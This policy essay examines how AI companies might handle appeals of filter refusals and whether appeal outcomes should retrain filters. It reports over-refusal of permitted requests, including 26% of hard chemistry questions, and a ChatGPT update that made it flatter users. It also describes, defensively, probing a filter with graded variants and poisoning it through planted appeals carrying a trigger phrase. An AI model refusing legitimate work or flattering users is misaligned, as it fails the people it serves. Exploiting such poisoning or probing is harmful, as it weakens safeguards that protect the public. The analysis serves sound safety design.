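| Dangerous biology or chemistry | Gathers the file and finds similar cases | A specialist decides, and a second one approves any release |
| Account ban | Sorts appeals by urgency | Someone who didn't impose the ban decides |

Human supervision can easily become a formality. A person who signs off 500 AI rulings an hour has about seven seconds for each. The company can test whether supervisors are reading the rulings by mixing in some that it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch.

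### What the reviewer may look at

On a closed record, the reviewer sees only the information that was available to the filter. Reviews are quick, users can't improve their chances by lying, and every reversal that correctly applies the policy shows that the filter made an error. On an open record, the user can add context, such as their profession or the purpose of a project.

*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post by tanwe on OpenAI's community forum, describes a ban that shows why context can matter. The user recruits cybersecurity staff and had pasted candidates' CVs, full of phrases such as "exploit development", into ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the account for cyber abuse and rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter. Nobody has verified this story, but if it is accurate, a reviewer who saw only the flagged phrases could easily have made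 the wrong decision, while one who saw the complete CVs might not have needed to ask about the user's job. A closed record should therefore contain the whole conversation and its files.

Open records have drawbacks too. As TSPA points out, free-text boxes attract false statements and abuse of staff, and users may put important legal information in them that the staff don't know how to handle. People who write well also gain an advantage.

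A company can combine the two by reviewing the closed record first and inviting evidence only if the answer under the policy depends on who is asking.

If the policy has changed since the refusal, the reviewer should apply the current version, because the user wants the answer now. The record should show whether the old policy allowed the request.

### How much weight to give the first decision

A reviewer can decide an appeal afresh, or defer to the first decision and overturn it only if it was unreasonable. Judges who hear disability appeals decide afresh, using the same five-step test as the examiners who made the first decision. Federal courts defer more, and generally uphold a judge's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

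Deference makes sense when the first decision-maker heard the witnesses or has special expertise. A filter has neither advantage, and a reviewer who asks only whether its block was reasonable will tend to uphold the safety margin instead of applying the policy. In the earlier example, 8,000 of the 16,000 appeals concerned wrongful refusals, and fresh review corrected 6,400 of them. If deferential reviewers corrected only the 4,000 most obvious errors, 2,400 more users would lose appeals they should have won.

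Reviewers have more reason to defer when a user challenges a human specialist's ruling. A generalist reviewing a second appeal shouldn't overrule a biologist about biology, but can check whether the biologist read the whole request and applied the right rule.

Even on a fresh review, the reviewer will sometimes be unsure whether the policy allows a request. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *L* the user's loss from a wrongful refusal, and *D* the damage from a wrongful release. Releasing the answer does more good than harm when

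*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If a coding answer is worth $20 to the user and releasing it by mistake would do $5 of damage on average, the reviewer should release it whenever *p* is above 20%. If the damage would average $10,000, *p* has to be above 99.8%. (These figures are invented, like the others for AI appeals in this section.) The company should set these thresholds for each topic in advance so that reviewers don't each choose their own. Reviewers should use the thresholds only when there is real doubt about what a request means or how the policy applies to it. Otherwise, they could use them to uphold blocks that the policy clearly doesn't support.

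### Capacity and queues

Suppose the 16,000 appeals in the earlier example arrive every month, and each takes ten minutes to review, including writing a short reply. That is about 2,670 hours of work a month, which requires 18 reviewers working 150 hours each. They can decide at most 16,200 appeals a month, so if the number of appeals doubles for three months, the team falls behind quickly.

| Month | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Waiting at the end | Wait for a new appeal |
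|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0 | Very short |
| 2 | 32,000 | 16,200 | 15,800 | 1 month |
| 3 | 32,000 | 16,200 | 31,600 | 2 months |
| 4 | 32,000 | 16,200 | 47,400 | 3 months |
| 5 | 16,000 | 16,200 | 47,200 | 3 months |

After the surge, the team has room for only 200 extra appeals a month, so clearing the backlog would take almost 20 years. With 24 reviewers, the same surge would leave 31,200 appeals waiting, and the team would clear them in less than six months. A new filter can double the number of appeals overnight, which is a reason to keep spare capacity even if it goes unused in a normal month.

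Social Security's hearing backlog grew even though requests for hearings declined every year from 2011 to 2016. Meanwhile, the agency went from 1,356 judges deciding 48 cases a month each in fiscal 2013 to 1,265 deciding 44 each two years later. By the end of fiscal 2016, about 1.1 million people were waiting, and the average case took 543 days, up from 426 in 2010.

Triage, or sorting appeals by urgency or difficulty, can shorten a queue. From late 2007, Social Security let senior attorneys read waiting files and approve clear cases without a hearing. They couldn't deny claims and had to pass the remaining cases to a judge. They approved about 45,000 cases in 2010, but the agency then cut the programme back out of concern about consistency. Hoynes and colleagues found that offices where more judges approved cases on paper had higher allowance rates. An AI check that can release answers but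 never uphold a block may similarly make a company more lenient, so the company should audit a sample of the answers the check releases.

Suppose a single faulty rule in a coding filter caused the extra 16,000 appeals in one month. The company has several ways to respond.

| Response | Reviewers' time | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Review every appeal in order | 2,670 hours | An individual ruling, often too late |
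| Triage, with the most urgent tenth first | 2,670 hours, of which the first 270 go to urgent cases | Quick rulings for those who need them most |
| Review a random sample of 200 | 33 hours | No rulings, but the company learns what went wrong |
| Sample, then correct the rule and clear the whole batch | 33 hours, plus the engineers' time | A ruling for everyone the rule affected |

If 196 of the 200 sampled blocks were wrongful, clearing the whole batch would also release about 320 forbidden answers, which is probably acceptable for routine coding. If only 120 were wrongful, clearing the batch would release about 6,400. In that case, the company should run the corrected filter on the stored requests, release those that pass, and have reviewers read the rest.

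TSPA says platforms rarely recheck old penalties after a policy change because there are too many. Rechecking takes much less effort when software can do most of it, provided the company still has the requests. If only 4% of the affected users appealed, the faulty rule caused 400,000 refusals, and most of the benefit of fixing it goes to people who never appealed.

### What a successful appeal changes

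The filter shouldn't block a request again after a reviewer has released it. TSPA warns of penalties that go back and forth because moderators and appeal reviewers disagree, and a filter that rescans the conversation at every turn could reverse a reviewer's decision within minutes. The ruling should therefore exempt the released material for the rest of that conversation, while the filter continues to check anything new.

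The company should also refund any charge for a wrongful refusal and remove the refusal from the account's record so that it can't contribute to a ban. Losing an honest appeal shouldn't count against the user either, or people with borderline cases will be afraid to file.

### Misuse of appeals

A successful appeal of a refusal can give a misuser the dangerous answer, so deliberate bad actors have a reason to appeal. TSPA's guide assumes that they rarely do, which may be true of someone who wants a spam post restored but is a poor assumption for refusals.

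The simplest abuse is mass filing. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up figures from the reports that very large platforms filed in the EU for the second half of 2025. The platforms issued 1.65 million suspensions for filing clearly unfounded complaints. YouTube issued 1.52 million of these, about one for every five complaints it handled. The totals don't show whether YouTube received many baseless complaints or defined "unfounded" very broadly.

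Users can submit repeat appeals without abusing the system. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, classified 10% of the user appeals in its EU report as duplicates. A company can merge duplicates and rule on them once. It should also leave them out of its reversal rate. Excluding them would raise Automattic's rate from 42% to 47%.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones, but only after a warning. Platforms must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of everything the person filed, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the person's intent. They must also explain their policy with examples.

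The share of lost appeals that triggers a suspension matters a great deal for honest users. Suppose a researcher files ten justified appeals, and reviewers wrongly reject each with a 20% probability. If three losses trigger a suspension, the researcher has a 32% chance of being suspended. If the threshold is nine losses out of ten, that chance falls to about four in a million, while someone who loses 95% of their appeals still has a 91% chance of suspension. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If reviewers keep misreading the same rule, the honest researcher could lose all ten appeals, so a second person should look at the file before any suspension. The suspension should cover only the right to appeal.

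Most users should get one appeal and, if they can point to a specific mistake, a second look by a different reviewer. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second look cuts the chance of wrongly losing from 20% to 4%, but raises the chance that a forbidden request succeeds from 5% to almost 10%. For the most dangerous subjects, one appeal may have to be enough.

Applicants may give false credentials, so the company should verify them before release. An email that appears to come from an applicant's employer proves little if the applicant supplied the address, so the company should find the employer's contact details itself.

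Appeals can also help people work out what a filter allows. Someone could write 32 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to clearly forbidden, and need only five appeals to find where approvals stop. The company can't hide the result, because a successful appellant gets the answer. But it can group similar requests from different accounts so that one reviewer sees the whole series, and limit how many variations a person may appeal. Instant AI reviews need stricter limits than human reviews because they allow much faster probing.

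### When an outside body is worth having

The Digital Services Act also lets users take certain disputes with online platforms to outside bodies. Regulators certify a body only if it is independent of both sides, has relevant expertise and doesn't tie its members' pay to the outcome. A certified body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The rulings aren't binding, but platforms must report what share of them they carry out.

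Maynard counts only 14,989 disputes that reached outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Users won 85.5% of the outside decisions, though at Appeals Centre Europe most of those wins were by default. CCIA Europe, a technology industry lobby, warns in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that uneven expertise among the bodies could make their decisions inconsistent. The disability judges show that this concern is reasonable, even though the lobby's members have an interest in weaker oversight.

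A 90-day review is useless to a student with a blocked question and an exam next week, but it can be worthwhile for a banned firm whose business depends on the service, especially if the AI company agrees by contract to follow the ruling. Outside review also suits disputes about whether a rule is too broad, because the AI company wrote the rule and shouldn't be the only judge of it.

An outside body could also check the company's reviewers by re-examining a random sample of the appeals they rejected. The body would review far fewer cases than if every refused user had a right of appeal, and it could expose a mistake that all the internal reviewers share.

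None of this works without records. For each case, the outside body needs:

- the complete conversation, including files and search results that the filter read
- the version of the filter, its score and the policy in force that day
- the notice the user received and the arguments in the appeal
- each reviewer's ruling, reasons and any checks they carried out
- for a ban, the account history and the evidence behind the decision

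A company that deletes conversations after 30 days has to preserve the file from the moment someone appeals until the time for outside review has passed. For biology and other dangerous subjects, outside reviewers will need security clearance and a system that prevents copying. Otherwise the company will have good reason to withhold the material, and users may win by default.

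## Whether appeal outcomes should train the model

A ruling on an appeal settles one user's case, but the company can also use it to find a broken rule or to train the filter to treat similar requests differently. Training could correct a mistake for everyone, including people who never appeal, but the filter could also learn whatever was unusual or wrong about the appeals.

### Five uses of an outcome

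Training is the heaviest of five uses, and each one needs more from the data than the one above it.

| Use | What the company does | What it needs from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faulty rule | Looks for clusters of successful appeals with one cause | A few genuine corrections, and someone to check the cause |
| Rewriting the policy | Clarifies a rule that reviewers read differently | The reviewers' reasons and disagreements |
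| Building a test set | Runs each new filter on decided cases | Carefully checked rulings, including correct refusals |
| Adjusting a threshold | Makes the filter block more or less readily | Unbiased estimates of both kinds of error |
| Training the filter or the model | Uses decided cases as examples | All of the above, protection against planted cases, and a way to undo the result |

Companies can neglect even the simplest use of appeal outcomes. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images, and its software removes posts that match them. Meta wrongly added a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, 215 users appealed the resulting removals and 98% of them won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the board.

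Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes alerts for sudden rises in appeals and an "appeals circuit breaker". The breaker suspends a group of matches once a small number of appeals have succeeded and the success rate is high enough, so that staff can review the entry again. For some established banks, staff pick out heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish the banks' error rates for each policy.

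People who appeal are unrepresentative, but that doesn't matter here because a person checks the entry before removing it permanently. An AI company could use the same breaker for a rule in a coding filter. But someone could switch off a safeguard in a biology filter this way by winning a few easy appeals, so there the alert should go to a specialist while the rule stays active.

Appeals can also change a filter by informing the written policy used to train it. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, it first rewrote the filter's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the filter. It then checked that the filter still generally flagged harmful and dual-use content. Anthropic doesn't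 mention appeals as a source for the new rules, though it asked users to keep sending feedback.

Appeals would fit into the first step. For example, a ruling that patients may ask what a lab result means could become a written rule, and the training examples would come from that rule. Experts can read a proposed rule and reject it, which is much harder to do with what a filter learns from thousands of conversations.

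The company can add the toxicology student's question to a test set and require every new filter to let it through. A filter that passes no longer repeats known mistakes, but its score is a poor estimate of its overall error rate because the test cases all come from appeals.

Using appeal outcomes to set a filter's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, is riskier. In the earlier example of one million refusals, half of the appealed refusals were wrongful, but only 20% of all refusals were. Engineers who saw only the appeals might stop blocking a range of scores because half of the appealed blocks in it were mistakes. If only 20% of all blocks in that range were mistakes, four out of five requests they let through would be forbidden.

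### The case for training

Appeals supply hard, real cases to train on. Researchers' test prompts tend to be single sentences, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, while an appealed coding session may include error logs, files and an hour of conversation. A reviewer has also already read the session and ruled on it, so labelling it costs the company less.

Justified appeals could be especially useful for finding what triggers excessive refusals, because each contains something that set off a refusal without breaking the policy. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces excessive refusal to the examples that teach models to refuse harmful requests. These examples also contain harmless wording, which becomes a trigger when the model learns to refuse other requests that contain it. The paper's remedy takes these triggers into account during safety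 training.

Supporters can also point to the 215 Facebook users, who each had to contest the same mistake separately. People whose cartoon was removed but who didn't appeal got no remedy. A filter that learned from the first few rulings would have left the other users' posts up, without an engineer having to spot the pattern. Engineers can easily remove one image from a bank, but a wrongful refusal often comes from a vague association between topics that nobody can delete by hand.

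### What the Appeals Council did with its rulings

The US Social Security Administration has tried something similar with human judges. Its Appeals Council reviews disability judges' decisions and can remand a case, or send it back to the judge. For years it remanded cases for much the same reasons. Council members knew roughly what judges got wrong but had no data to prove it, and remands alone weren't changing how judges worked.

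Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, report that in March 2008 staff who reviewed cases also began answering questions about how the judge had applied the agency's policies, such as whether the judge had considered each required issue. The set grew to more than 500 questions, though each case needed only some of them. The answers let the Council count errors by type, and by 2012 it distinguished about 170 types.

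The Council gave the results back to the judges. Judges used software called "How MI Doing" to compare themselves with their colleagues, and the Council began adding short training modules to it that explained particular errors and how to avoid them. The Council also used heat maps, which are colour-coded tables of data, to find policies that nearly all judges had trouble with. It took this as a sign that the policy was unclear.

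From fiscal 2011, the Council's new quality division also reviewed a random sample of 3,500 to 7,100 unappealed decisions a year. Most were awards, which claimants have little reason to contest, so these reviews could find mistaken approvals that appeals would almost never reveal. An AI company needs similar reviews alongside appeals to catch forbidden requests that its filter lets through.

| | Fiscal 2010 | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2014 |
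|---|---|---|---|
| Share of appealable decisions that claimants took to the Council | 39.5% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Share of the Council's rulings that were remands | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Court remands as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

Ray and Lubbers credit the data work with dramatic gains. The agency's inspector general also found quality problems in 66% of the decisions it examined from fiscal 2010 but only 28% from fiscal 2013. But Ray was a senior judge on the Council who helped to build the system, and there was no comparison group. The Council's remand rate could have fallen because judges improved or because the Council became harder to persuade. The courts are independent, and their remand rate lost most of its improvement in 2014. (That rate is rough, because many of a year's remands concern cases filed earlier.)

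GAO later found that strict and lenient judges still ruled very differently in 2015, and the veterans' programme that Ames and colleagues studied shows that collecting quality data can achieve nothing. The Appeals Council is therefore a promising precedent for recording the reasons behind rulings, but weak evidence that feeding rulings back makes decisions more accurate.

A judge who receives an explanation can decide that it doesn't fit the next case, while training adjusts a filter to match whatever answer the company supplies.

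### Selective labels

In training data, the label is the answer the system should learn, here "allow" or "refuse". Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases are labelled. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

Bail is the usual example, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. Courts want to predict which defendants would fail to appear for trial, but they learn this only about defendants whom a judge released. Suppose judges are more willing to release people whose families come to court, and the file doesn't record who came. A program trained on released defendants will then underestimate the risk from detained defendants whose files look the same. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability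 under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

Appeals data pass through two rounds of selection. The filter refuses some requests, and users contest some of those refusals. The data therefore contain no requests that the filter allowed and few refusals that users thought too trivial to contest. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data come from the system the evaluators hope to improve.

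Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A very lenient judge releases nearly everyone, so the outcomes of most of that judge's cases are known. Researchers can work out what would have happened if a program had detained the riskiest of those defendants, then compare the result with a stricter judge's record. The method requires the judges to see similar cases, so it doesn't transfer to appeals, where users choose which refusals reviewers see.

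AI companies have a simpler solution, which is to have a reviewer read the unappealed refusals. This takes about five minutes per refusal and usually shows whether it was wrongful, which supplies the missing label. Courts can't do the same because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Reweighting two groups

A company might try to avoid even that cost by correcting the appeal data mathematically. Suppose programmers and patients each suffer 50,000 wrongful refusals. Programmers appeal 10% of theirs and patients 1%, which gives 5,000 and 500 cases, and reviewers rule correctly on all of them. These figures are invented, like the others for AI appeals in this section. Programmers supply 91% of the cases but suffer only half of the wrongful refusals. A filter trained on these cases would learn much more about programmers' error logs than about patients'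 lab results.

The standard correction weights each case by the inverse of its group's appeal rate:

weight = 1 / appeal rate

| Group | Wrongful refusals | Appeal rate | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Patients | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |

Each group now has the same influence on training. The price is variance, meaning that the result depends more on which few patients happened to appeal. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

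effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 100,000² / (5,000 × 10² + 500 × 100²), or about 1,818, so the 5,500 weighted cases give roughly as precise an average as 1,818 wrongful refusals drawn at random. One mislabelled patient case also causes as much error as ten mislabelled programmer cases, because it has ten times the weight.

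The company could cap the weights at 20. This would raise the effective sample size to about 5,143, but patients would then make up only a sixth of the weighted total.

The company also has to know the appeal rates. The appeal records contain only the 5,000 and the 500, so the two figures of 50,000 have to come from a random audit. If the audit mistakenly put the patients' wrongful refusals at 75,000, each patient case would get a weight of 150 and patients would make up 60% of the total.

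Even with the right rates, the method depends on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out for selective labels in general. One is that labels are missing at random after the company accounts for everything it records about each case. If the patients who appealed mostly asked about drug doses and those who gave up mostly asked about symptoms, counting each dose question 100 times won't train the filter to handle symptom questions. The company can treat the topics as separate groups, but it can't adjust for differences it never recorded.

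The other condition is overlap, meaning that every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people decide some kinds of case the same way every time.

A third group might have 50,000 wrongful refusals, all among customers of an app that never passes on refusal notices. If none of them appealed, their weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no cases to apply it to. Even if five found the appeal form, it would hardly help, because each would get a weight of 10,000 and the effective sample size of all 5,505 cases would fall to about 45.

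Auditors could instead read 500 of this group's refusals in about 42 hours. If 20% were wrongful, they would find 100 examples. The company needs an audit to calculate the weights anyway, so it may as well train on the audited cases.

### What a ruling doesn't prove

Training on appeal outcomes also treats every ruling as correct. In the example of one million refusals, 400 of the 6,800 reversals (6%) released forbidden answers, and 1,600 of the 9,200 upheld refusals (17%) were wrongful. Training the filter on the upheld appeals would reinforce the wrongful refusals that reviewers had missed.

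Agarwal and colleagues describe a reversal as a platform's own concession, because the second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the first. Reversals are enough to establish a minimum number of mistakes, but training requires the right answer in each case.

A filter trained on correct appeal rulings can still learn the wrong rule. When a virologist wins an appeal by proving where they work, the original refusal was correct without that proof. If the training data records only that the request was allowed, the filter may learn to allow the same question from anyone.

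Similarly, an upheld refusal doesn't prove that the request was harmful. The policy may reserve the answer for vetted users, or the reviewer may have been uncertain. In the previous section's example, a reviewer had to be 99.8% sure that the policy allowed a dangerous-looking request before releasing an answer. If reviewers were typically 95% sure that the policy allowed the requests they refused, and their confidence was accurate, it would allow 19 out of 20 of them. Labelling them all "forbidden" would widen the filter's safety margin every time it was retrained.

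### How people respond

If appeal outcomes train the filter, attackers can use appeals to manipulate it. An attacker could send harmless questions that sound dangerous, put the same odd phrase in all of them, and appeal every refusal. Reviewers would reverse the refusals, and the filter might learn to treat the phrase as a sign that a request is safe. The attacker could then add the phrase to a forbidden request. Better reviewers wouldn't prevent this, because the reversals would all be correct.

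Reweighting makes the attack easier. In the earlier example, 50 planted appeals from accounts posing as patients would count as 5,000 cases, almost 5% of the weighted total. The company can limit how much any account or group of similar requests contributes, but an attacker with many accounts can vary the wording to avoid these limits.

Reviewers may change their behaviour too. In the previous section's coding example, with $20 at stake for the user and $5 of damage from a mistaken release, reviewers had to be only 20% sure that the policy allowed the answer. If reviewers know that one release will also let 1,000 similar requests through, they may multiply the possible damage by 1,000 and forget that the benefit grows as well. They would then want to be 99.6% sure, and users with good cases would lose their appeals because of how a release might change the filter.

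The Appeals Council kept its focused reviews separate from decisions on individual claims. It carried them out after the agency had begun paying benefits and didn't use them to change the outcomes. An AI company can likewise have appeal reviewers rule only on the request in front of them and have a separate team decide later which rulings to train on.

Training also changes who appeals next. Suppose training on the unweighted cases removes 80% of programmers' wrongful refusals but only 10% of patients'. If appeal rates stay the same, appeals against wrongful refusals fall from 5,500 to 1,450, a drop of 74%, while wrongful refusals fall by only 45%. A company that judges the training by the drop in appeals will overestimate the improvement.

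This loop partly corrects itself, because patients now file 31% of those appeals, so the next round of training will help them more. But if patients have learned that the service isn't much use for health questions, their appeal rate might fall to 0.2%. They would then file only 90 appeals, compared with 1,000 from programmers, and the filter would keep improving for programmers, whom it already serves best.

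### What training has achieved so far

Recent experiments show that training can reduce wrongful refusals, though it usually makes the model slightly less safe. The experiments used test prompts rather than real appeals, and mostly small open models.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how the refusals in training examples are worded. A typical one has a stock apology followed by a reason. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the refusals. The results for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, were:

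| Refusals in the training examples | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The apology apparently made the model react to alarming words instead of meaning. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, was about the same with or without it. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 prompts, so the rise from 2% to 6% could be chance. But a second model, Mistral-7B, went from 0% to 6% on the same test, which makes a small but real loss of safety more likely.

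If the result carries over to real appeals, a company should save the reviewer's specific reason for upholding a refusal along with the verdict, because the model would learn more from "This asks how to make a named poison" than from "refused".

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why models refuse harmless requests even when every training label is correct. Each example nudges the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. They found that harmful examples nearly all push the same way, so their effects add up, while harmless examples push in scattered directions. A harmless request that looks dangerous gets caught up in the shared push. To track this, they measure how much the model prefers refusing such a request:

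preference for refusal = log *P*(refusal) − log *P*(helpful answer)

They prove that a training step on harmful examples increases this preference under conditions they consider likely. Adding a few thousand successful appeals labelled "allow" may therefore achieve less than a company expects. Giving harmful examples less weight would help, but it could also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

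Their method, GOAL, leaves the harmful examples alone and changes the gradient *g* of each harmless lookalike to

*g* − *Pg*

where *Pg* is the part of *g* that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request more differently. Compared with the second-best method, GOAL improved over-refusal results by up to 14.03% and safety by up to 1.20%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) pursues the same separation with an extra training stage.

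*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) trains a model to consider harmful readings of a request in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. Kim and Kumar include harmless prompts in the training because without them a model can collapse into refusing everything. In an early version, one reward covered both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on ordinary tasks, and the answers to those tasks became less helpful. Using separate rewards for the two parts fixed this, and the final model had the best balance of safety and helpfulness among the open models of its size and class that they tested.

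A company can also reduce refusals without retraining the model. The method in *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) changes how a model chooses its next word. Across five test sets, it cut refusals of harmless queries by 10.35% on average and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares new content with a library of decided cases and takes a vote among the most similar ones. Adding more cases to the vote helps less after about 16. This approach could suit appeals because a company could delete a bad ruling from the library at once. But selection is still a problem, because common labels can dominate the vote and near-duplicates can multiply one labelling error.

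At scale, a small drop in the catch rate can let through thousands more violations. In the earlier example of 100 million requests, the filter caught 90% of 100,000 violations and wrongly blocked 199,800 harmless requests. If training on appeal outcomes halved the wrongful blocks but cut the catch rate to 86%, the filter would let through 99,900 more harmless requests and 4,000 more violations, or about one more violation for every 25 more harmless requests.

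### When user reactions trained ChatGPT

No AI provider has published a rule on whether appeal rulings train its filters. Anthropic doesn't say on its appeals page whether it learns from the results. The closest public record, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), concerns simpler feedback. It explains how an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

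The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company's usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

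Ratings are a cruder signal than appeals because no reviewer checks them, and several changes contributed to the failure. The failure is still a good reason to train a filter before training the main model. A filter only blocks or allows, so engineers know which two errors to look for, while changes to the main model can affect its behaviour in ways nobody thought to test.

### Terms that both sides could accept

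Taking most of the labels from a random audit would largely resolve opponents' objection about selection bias. Supporters would give up little, because the company could still use appeals to decide which topics to audit more heavily. Appealed conversations could also make up a small, capped part of the training data, as long as a second reviewer reached the same ruling on each one without seeing the first.

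The company should record the reason for every ruling. It should use only reversals that correct the written policy as "allow" examples in training, and leave out those granted out of goodwill, because of new credentials or by default. It should use an upheld refusal as a "refuse" example only if the reviewers were confident that the policy forbids the request for that kind of user.

Supporters would have to accept a delay. If the company holds rulings for three months before training on them, most second appeals will be over and staff will have had time to notice clusters of planted cases. The delay shouldn't apply to faulty rules, which engineers can correct as soon as they find them.

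Before each release, the company should test the new filter on two sets of requests, one allowed and one forbidden, that it never uses for training. With 1,000 forbidden requests and a catch rate of about 90%, the margin of error is just under two percentage points. The company should decide beforehand how large a drop in the catch rate would block the release, and supporters of training should agree to that limit before they see how many wrongful refusals the new filter removes.

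The allowed set has to include specialist work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tests an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters, reports that they wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder test. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Part of the problem was therefore the filters' limited understanding of chemistry, and more appeals might not fix that.

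Someone who appeals a refused medical question wants an answer, and may not want the conversation to become training data. The company should ask for permission to train on it separately, and declining should not affect the appeal. Some groups will agree more often than others, so the audit also has to measure this selection. The company should record which conversations trained each version of the filter, so that it can leave out withdrawn ones the next time it trains.

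Finally, the company must be able to restore an earlier version of its filter. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version of its model in about 24 hours because it had kept a copy. A company that retrains its filter every week should keep several old versions, since a planted phrase might go unnoticed for months.

On these terms, opponents could reasonably accept training on appeals for coding and everyday questions, where wrongly releasing an answer usually does little damage. They would still be right to refuse direct training on appeals for biology, chemistry and other subjects where a single bad answer could be catastrophic. In those subjects, specialists can rewrite the rules in response to successful appeals and approve examples for training the filter.
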